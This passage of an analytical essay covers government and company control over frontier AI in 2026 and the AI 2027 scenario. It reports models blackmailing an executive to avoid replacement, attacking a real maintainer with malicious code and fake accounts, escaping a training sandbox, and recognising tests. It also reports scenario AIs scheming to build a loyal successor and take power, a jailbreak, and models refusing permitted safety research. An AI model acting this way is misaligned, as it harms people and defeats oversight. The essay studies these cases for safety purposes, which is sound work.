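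Henderson seems to have the better reading. A company that says in writing what its product may not be used for gives a buyer good reason to shop elsewhere, but it isn't deceiving anyone. The majority was still right to worry about a model failing in the field. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down unexpectedly and making an operation fail. Soldiers who depend on Claude would be in danger whether it stopped out of malice or principle. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude to deal with that danger, without calling Anthropic a national security risk.

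If either Katsas or Rao had agreed with Henderson, Anthropic would have won. Fifteen outside briefs supported the company, including those from retired officers, former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only one supported the Pentagon. The people behind those briefs had influence, but the decision belonged to three judges, a smaller group than OpenBrain's Oversight Committee. But judges have to publish their reasons, and the losing side can appeal.

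On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, so Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to rehear this case too. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government would probably appeal Lin's ruling.

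### What the injunction changed

Lin's March injunction restored the legal position as it stood on the morning of 27 February. Anthropic benefited mainly outside the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Government lawyers later pointed out that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but the injunction was in force by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what the measures would have done.

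Some parts of the government wanted to work with Anthropic again. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, the company's new model. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency were already using it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so even the Pentagon's boycott seems to have had exceptions.

Lin could forbid the government from punishing Anthropic unlawfully, but her injunction didn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from the company. She said the Pentagon could move to other AI suppliers by any lawful means. She also had no authority over the second label. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. When Lin cancelled the first label for good in August, the government argued that the second was a separate decision, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's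 court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

Delay also favoured the Pentagon. In early March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by the start of September. The D.C. Circuit ruled more than three weeks after that deadline. Even if Anthropic had won, the Pentagon would probably have finished most of the removal by then, and its staff would have been using something else.

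The label can also affect companies that it doesn't legally cover. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* adds that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon. A company that drops Claude as a precaution does what Hegseth asked for in February, even though Lin struck down his order.

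Anthropic had sued over its own punishment, so the courts ruled on that and not on whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even if Anthropic had won both cases, the Pentagon could have bought another company's model and used it for anything that company's contract and the law allowed. Americans who might come under surveillance weren't parties to either case. Anthropic's lawsuits could still make it safer for other laboratories to refuse such military uses of their models.

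### Who could have sued over the merger in AI 2027

A court can change events only if someone with standing sues, the defendant has broken a law, and the ruling comes in time. Anthropic met all three conditions when it challenged Trump's ban. It was losing customers, it had a strong First Amendment claim, and it got an injunction 27 days after the announcement. It also had standing to challenge the second label, but two judges found that the Pentagon had broken no law, and their ruling came almost too late to matter.

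A court challenge would be stronger against the forced merger in *AI 2027*, in which five companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain for nominal payments. The table lists who might have gone to court.

| Who could sue | Harm | Likely legal ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five companies | Loss of their computers | The act doesn't allow a forced sale to a competitor | Their leaders have agreed not to sue |
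| Their shareholders | Loss of valuable assets | The directors gave away assets in return for jobs in the merged project | The directors can say the President left them no choice |
| Their customers | Loss of a service | Broken contracts | The act protects companies that break contracts to obey an order |
| State attorneys general | Less competition | Merger law | The act may protect the companies |
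| A member of the public | The same fears as everyone else | None obvious | No standing |

The companies' case would depend on what the Defense Production Act allows. The original act of 1950 let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The President can still require companies to fill government orders first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Government lawyers would argue that "facilities" includes datacentres. The companies would answer that deciding who uses a datacentre is very different from forcing its owner to sell it. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act but chose the label instead, so neither court had to decide how much power the act gives the government over an AI company.

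If the act did authorise the sale, the Constitution would still require fair compensation, but owners usually have to sue for it afterwards and can't use the claim to stop the sale. A company that lost the argument about the act might therefore eventually receive a large sum, but OpenBrain would keep the computers.

American courts have ruled quickly in a similar case. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and a judge ruled for them three weeks later. An appeals court suspended the judge's order, so the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. On the same schedule, the Supreme Court would rule on the merger in January 2028, before the President in AI 2027 decides in February to race China.

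The five companies might well lose, however, because the President in AI 2027 has a statute to rely on, which Truman lacked. He could also make the argument that persuaded the D.C. Circuit in April 2026, that judges shouldn't manage how the country obtains vital AI during a conflict.

Whether the rivals' leaders would sue matters more than how fast the courts work. Anthropic sued ten days after Trump's announcement, although it hoped to keep the government as a customer. This is some evidence that an AI company will fight a president who threatens its business. It is weaker evidence that the leaders would fight the merger, because nobody offered Anthropic a share in running the most powerful AI in the world. If the leaders accepted such an offer, their companies' shareholders would be the most likely plaintiffs. They could ask a state court to block the deal, arguing that the executives had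 put their own new jobs ahead of the company.

A late victory would help the companies less than an early one. After two months, a judge could still order OpenBrain to return the computers, but she couldn't easily undo whatever OpenBrain had learned by using them. The companies would therefore need a preliminary injunction, and Lin's in the Anthropic case took 17 days.

It isn't clear that we should want an injunction against the merger. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the merger helps America keep its lead while OpenBrain works on safety, and it stops five other companies from racing ahead. An injunction would prevent one group from controlling half the world's computing power for AI, but it would also let the five companies resume racing. A judge would decide whether the President had exceeded his powers, and she might have no legal basis for considering which outcome was safer.

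A lawsuit against the use of Agent-4 in October would be much harder, because OpenBrain hasn't yet hurt anyone and a person who fears extinction has no more standing than anybody else. A seventeen-day delay would also do far more harm than it would in a case against the merger. Agent-4 thinks at 60 times human speed, so it would get almost three years of thinking done in that time, whereas the merger comes as OpenBrain is taking Agent-4 out of use. SB 1047 would at least have provided a plaintiff, California's attorney general.

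## The Fable 5 shutdown and other decisions taken by a few people in 2026

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department got the company's two newest models switched off worldwide in less than a day. They stayed off for more than two weeks, during which no judge or legislator ruled on the decision. The shutdown is the best real-world evidence for the scenario writers' view that a handful of people can decide what happens to a frontier AI model.

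Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing such models before release. Companies would take part voluntarily, and the order explicitly avoided a licensing system, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

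### Friday 12 June

That week, researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon builds its own AI models, but it is also Anthropic's main cloud provider and one of its largest investors. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The White House then had the National Security Agency (NSA) check the finding, and the NSA concluded that users could get around the safeguards.

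At about 1 p.m. on Friday, the White House reportedly called Anthropic and told it to take both models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban applied even to those inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

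The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened between the call and the letter. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who complained that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns and claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that officials gave no details in the first call and that the company never refused to fix anything.

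They also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The report that worried officials included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model Anthropic later tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred security experts also thought the jailbreak posed little danger. An official told Axios that the ban was also meant to keep the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, and fixing the jailbreak wouldn't have met that concern.

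Amazon owned part of Anthropic and sold Fable 5 through its cloud service, so it would have been odd for it to sabotage the model, even though its role looks suspicious. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. If the reports are right, Jassy influenced the order but did not make the final decision.

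### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter included a threat of prosecution.

He cited a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require a licence where an export might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreign person.

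It is also unclear whether using an AI model counts as an export. Someone in Canada who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

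The government's best reply is that foreign users could take much of what makes the model valuable through distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a skilled programmer can likewise reconstruct source code from a finished program, though laboriously. The rules still don't treat showing the program to a foreigner in America as an export of its source code, so a judge might well have struck the order down.

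### Eighteen days

On 14 June, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban. Four days later, nearly a week into the shutdown, two Democratic and two Republican House members who specialise in AI sent him twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had followed the required public notice process, and who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

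Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. As a customer that had lost a service, it had a good claim to standing. But Judge Lin had taken 17 days to grant Anthropic an injunction in March, and at that pace Legion would have won one on 10 July, nine days after Fable 5 came back.

Anthropic didn't join the lawsuit. It met with officials daily and trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

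The lawsuit may have hurried Lutnick a little, because a ruling against the order could have taken away a power the department found useful. But the talks had begun before any outsider objected, and they explain the result well enough. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick credited "significant progress" with Anthropic and the company's commitment to work with the government on releases. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for their tests.

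At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, after both models were back, Kessler said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told another member that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate. Lutnick had kept those tools available by withdrawing the order before a judge could rule on it.

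Anthropic had sued the Pentagon in March, and it seems to have had a good case against the Commerce Department in June. But *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a long fight with the government could have spoiled the sale. Talks also seemed likely to bring the models back sooner. These incentives make it easier to believe that the rival executives in *AI 2027* would cooperate with the president instead of suing him.

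For 18 days, Lutnick could decide who used the two models. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But Anthropic's older models stayed online, and its American staff could presumably keep using the new ones for research. A similar letter to OpenBrain would have barred its foreign researchers from using Agent-4 but let their American colleagues continue working with it.

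### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped twice without being ordered to. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk. This earlier commitment influenced the decision, but it didn't really bind OpenAI, which had written the rule, judged for itself whether Astra had reached that level, and could change the policy. OpenAI was already rewriting it at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Anthropic had made a similar promise to pause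 and withdrew it in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in a network filter and escaped its restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company's kill switch failed. According to the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from that day until 1 October. It announced the pause only several days after the escape. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. President Trump told reporters that America wouldn't be "putting on brakes", but OpenAI stayed paused.

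OpenAI doesn't appear to have named the person or group that had to be confident, or that ordered either pause. It has been clearer about smaller stoppages. In August it described a monitoring system that sends serious alerts to its safety, security and research teams, which it expects to pause the activity concerned, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. By November, software could stop a training job automatically if a model reached the internet, and a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

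Fairly junior staff may therefore be able to stop one job, but top executives presumably still decide whether to pause work across the whole company and when to restart it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff in September that he might coordinate a pause with rival laboratories. He would probably not have said this unless he expected to be able to pause OpenAI's own work. The charity's safety committee also has powers over development, but there is no public sign that it ordered either pause or approved the restarts.

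The decision to restart deserves at least as much scrutiny as the decision to stop, whether or not the pauses were wise. An unnecessary pause delays the company by a week or two, but a model that escapes after a hasty restart may be impossible to recall. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes OpenAI's new defences, including what the company's own models found when it set them to look for ways out. OpenAI published it on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, so outsiders could examine the evidence only after the company had acted on it.

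OpenAI now requires a review before its staff can use a research model, and another before the model is released. These reviews could act as a check on the executives if the reviewers are free to refuse approval.

Anthropic also paused some of its training, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. Anthropic then arranged an independent review by METR, which tests AI models.

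### A request about cryptography

In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the report by 4 December, according to Faisal's (2026) *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

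While testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They hadn't broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work and finish it.

The companies responded on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether every company agreed to one.

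Although a company can legally turn down a request, it is hard to say how free Anthropic or OpenAI felt to refuse the NSA. Anthropic had turned down a request around midday on 12 June and received a compulsory order later that day. Two weeks later, according to Newsday, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers because the administration asked it to.

The shutdown doesn't seem to have discouraged the companies from sharing bad news, at least in this case. In June, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) had said that laboratories might stop cooperating if the government responded so aggressively. Both companies nevertheless reported weaknesses that officials might otherwise not have heard about for months.

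The decision about what to disclose was more important than the decision to pause research, because a company can quickly resume research but nobody can take back a published method for breaking a common cipher. A few people at two companies and several agencies decided what to disclose for everyone who banks or sends messages online. They had a good reason to keep the group small, since publishing the details would help attackers before the public could switch to newer cryptography.

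The secrecy also left people confused. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies did not name any affected algorithm, but they said the government's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, so people at least know what to switch to.

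VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the Fable 5 order may be unusual mainly because hundreds of millions of people noticed it.

The table compares the three cases.

| | Fable 5 order | OpenAI's pauses | Cryptography request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the first move | Commerce Secretary, after White House calls | Unnamed people at OpenAI | NSA, reportedly |
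| Whether the company could refuse | Only by risking penalties or winning in court | It was the company's own choice | Yes, with some risk of an order |
| Who could end it | Commerce Secretary or a judge | OpenAI | Each company |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | Two weeks, then 11 days | Unclear whether it began |
| When the public found out | The same day | When OpenAI announced it | Weeks later, from the press |

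### Rules for the next emergency

Critics of the Fable 5 order mainly objected that it followed no public procedure. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called it "a standardless export letter". That same month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but only after an outside assessment and with protection against arbitrary decisions.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model. Before shutting one down, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". The finding would reach the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours, and the shutdown order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence.

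The need for speed is an argument on the other side. If Amazon's jailbreak had unlocked serious hacking abilities, criminals could have used it that weekend, and even a fast injunction would have come far too late. Representative Ted Lieu argues in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack operated on the internet unchecked for four days. He and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, have proposed a law that would let the federal cybersecurity agency require laboratories to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. CyberScoop warns that this won't be simple, and the failure of OpenAI's own switch in September supports the warning.

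Lieu also signed the June letter asking Lutnick to justify himself. The two positions are consistent, because the need for speed may justify one official acting alone on the first afternoon but doesn't justify leaving the order without outside review for the next 18 days.

The 48-hour rule would have helped with that, since Congress would have seen the evidence by Sunday evening. The 30-day limit would have changed nothing, because Lutnick withdrew the order sooner. The requirement of ongoing harm seems too strict. In October 2027, Agent-4 hasn't yet hurt anyone, so a president who wanted to stop it couldn't make the finding. A better rule would also cover serious risks that haven't yet caused harm and models that a company uses only internally. The president could then shut Agent-4 down at once, and Congress could examine the researchers' memo while the model was off.

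## The AI's own choices, in the stories and in tests

Some of Agent-4's decisions in *AI 2027* matter as much as the committee's six-to-four vote. OpenBrain asks it to build a successor, Agent-5, that follows the company's Spec, but Agent-4 builds one that serves Agent-4. It hasn't worked out what it ultimately wants, so it gives Agent-5 a single goal, which Gatlen quotes in a long response to the scenario: "make the world safe for Agent-4". If Agent-4 had done as OpenBrain asked, the vote to continue might not have led to any deaths.

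Agent-5 soon has enough influence to consider an open coup, but it prefers to wait while officials voluntarily give it more power. If it had not waited, it might have won sooner, or it might have failed and given people the clear warning they never get.

An AI's honesty matters just as much in the slowdown ending. In July 2028, DeepCent-2, China's misaligned model, secretly offers to betray China in return for a guaranteed share of the resources of space. Safer-4 reports the offer to the American government, and the President accepts it. If Safer-4 had kept quiet, the two AIs could have agreed on something much worse for humans, who would have had little chance of finding out. If what these AIs do counts as choosing, their choices can decide the outcome.

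Agent-4 could plausibly have acted differently. Agent-5 will be smarter than Agent-4, so Agent-4 has much the same problem with its successor that OpenBrain has with Agent-4. Gatlen suggests that Agent-4 might deliberately work slowly until it was sure of Agent-5's loyalty. He puts the chance that Agent-4 would be satisfied within a month at about 21%, and the chance of a delay of at least three months if it wasn't at about 58%. Together, these figures imply about a 46% chance that Agent-4's caution would delay Agent-5 by three months or more. Gatlen says his figures are only guesses, but a three-month delay would be longer than the two months the committee has to change its mind in the race ending.

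The bargain with DeepCent-2 could also have failed. Gatlen considers a similar deal in the race ending and imagines that if the two AIs fought, the stronger would win 40% of the time, the weaker would win 10% of the time, and both would be destroyed the other half. A deal that gave them 80% and 20% chances of winning would be twice as good for both. But the weaker AI can't check whether a much smarter one will keep its word, so it might fight anyway.

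### Why the story doesn't branch on them

*AI 2027* treats Agent-4's conduct as already settled by its training. It describes training as "baking in" a basic personality and drives, such as a drive to be effective. Both endings assume that Agent-4 is misaligned. On this view, the turning point for Agent-4 came when OpenBrain trained it, and by October only the humans still have decisions to make.

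Another reason is practical, since officials and executives who read the scenario might one day sit on such a committee, whereas nobody expects to persuade Agent-4. But AI models learn from text on the internet, and Harms expects Agent-4 to have read AI 2027, which weakens this reason.

A problem with the main argument is that human conduct has causes too. The committee members have careers to protect, a rival in China and a lot of power to lose. They go through the same months and read the same memo in both endings, yet the story lets them vote either way, a freedom it doesn't give Agent-4.

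Many philosophers, called compatibilists, think that a decision can have causes and still be a choice. On one version of this view, a person chooses if she would have acted differently given good reasons to, even if her upbringing explains why she responds to those reasons. An AI could meet that standard without being conscious. AI 2027 takes a similar approach to understanding, inviting readers who doubt that an AI understands anything to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands".

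Training might also leave a model's behavior undetermined in a way that matters more for the plot. Agent-5 waits because waiting serves its goals, so the same goals could have led it to attack if its prospects had been different. A model may also have no settled goals. When OpenBrain trains Agent-1, its alignment team wonders whether the model is robustly committed to honesty or will become dishonest in some new situation. The story leaves this question open for Agent-1 but settles it by the time of Agent-4.

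In judging whether an AI chooses, it matters whether its conduct changes in response to reasons. Variation alone wouldn't show choice, since rolling a die also gives different results. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. In one version, they asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

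This suggests that the model's behavior depended on what it believed. But the researchers didn't control what it believed, so something else could have caused both the belief and the blackmail. An incident in July 2026 led to a better experiment, in which researchers changed what the model knew.

### An attack during a test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested how well several models could hack by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

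In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code. UK AISI found no real-world harm.

The people who could have changed this outcome were UK AISI's testers and someone outside the test, not executives or officials. The testers could have prevented the attack by leaving internet access off, and they no longer turn it on by default. Once the attack was under way, it needed approval from the person outside the test, who rejected the code.

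### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had referred to the maintainer as a "persona", as if he or she were a character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

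After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But with all 16 clarifications, it still attacked in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's conduct varied, but an explicit instruction changed it far more than facts about who would get hurt did. This is evidence that training does not fix exactly what a model will do. It also weakens the hope that an AI will stop once it knows it is harming someone.

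Three runs in 25 is still a high rate for a model told not to attack. If each run has a 12% chance of an attack, the chance of at least one in 20 independent runs is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, and at that scale an AI that nearly always makes the right choice could still make the wrong one many times a day.

Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments for what it was doing. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such files. It sometimes argued that the environment must be fake because the date was 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever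 conclusion let them finish the task. They couldn't check this directly because they lacked detailed information about the training.

Other models had milder versions of the problem. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, so the result depends partly on the question. People can be inconsistent in this way too, as when a driver who sincerely agrees that texting at the wheel is dangerous answers a message on the way home.

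### Eight models compared

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model reached the final stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. It also gives the main reason found in the model's reasoning when it stopped short.

| Model | Developer | Runs reaching the final stage | Main reason for stopping |
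|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
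| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5's looks like restraint. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it thought an attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have attacked. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because it often ran out of room to continue before the test ended.

GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it reasoned, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet, although the attacks were still outside its task.

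Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The improvement could come from better values or from a better ability to recognize tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation. Anthropic knows more than UK AISI about how it trained the models, but it also has more incentive to credit the training.

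eWeek reports that an earlier Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. UK AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1 was much lower, at 0.3%. The two tests measured different things, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a model's score in one kind of situation is clearly a poor guide to how it will act in another.

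Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had blamed this incident and three others on weak operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low".

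These results suggest that training changes the odds of what a model will do, often by a lot, but doesn't determine what it does every time. A scenario could reflect this by branching on what the AI does. If Agent-4 were as variable as Mythos 5, it would hold back in four runs out of ten, but a writer who always followed the most likely path would have it attack every time. Agent-4 may well be more consistent than Mythos 5, because AI 2027 gives it long-term goals, while Mythos 5 seems to have acted mainly to finish its task.

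### Refusal as a check on power

An AI that can refuse to do harm might be able to stop a person from seizing power. Coups need the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AIs do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter will need fewer people who could refuse.

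Anthropic addresses this danger in its constitution for Claude, the company's equivalent of a Spec, published in January 2026. The constitution asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help with such power grabs even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the constitution forbids outright.

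A rule like this could matter more for an AI than for any single soldier. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, each with a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the plotter replaces them with 20 copies of one model, and the copies all act alike, the chance is 90%. But a model that reliably refused would stop the plot. Real officers influence one another and copies of a model don't always act alike, so the true difference is probably smaller.

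Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people give instructions to human and AI agents in tasks where cheating was profitable. The AI agents were much more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The cheating was petty and the models were older, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to a coup, but they suggest that replacing people with AIs can remove some refusals.

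It is easy to be too reassured when a model says it wouldn't help with a coup. Mythos 5 gave the right answers about the maintainer and attacked anyway. A better test would make the power grab part of a long, ordinary-looking job and see what the model did. Unlike a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd, who can see the crowd, a model updating a list of security clearances may not know why certain people are losing theirs.

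### Refusing good orders

An AI that can refuse bad orders may also refuse good ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with the research. In *AI 2027*, the safety team's plan would have been at risk if Agent-3 had refused to design a safer replacement for Agent-4.

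Legitimacy is also hard to judge in an emergency. The Commerce Secretary's order against Fable 5 would do badly on the constitution's criteria, because it followed no public procedure and no judge reviewed it. But a president who wanted to shut Agent-4 down in time might have to act in a similar way. An AI that refused to help him because the order looked like an abuse of power could contribute to the disaster he was trying to prevent.

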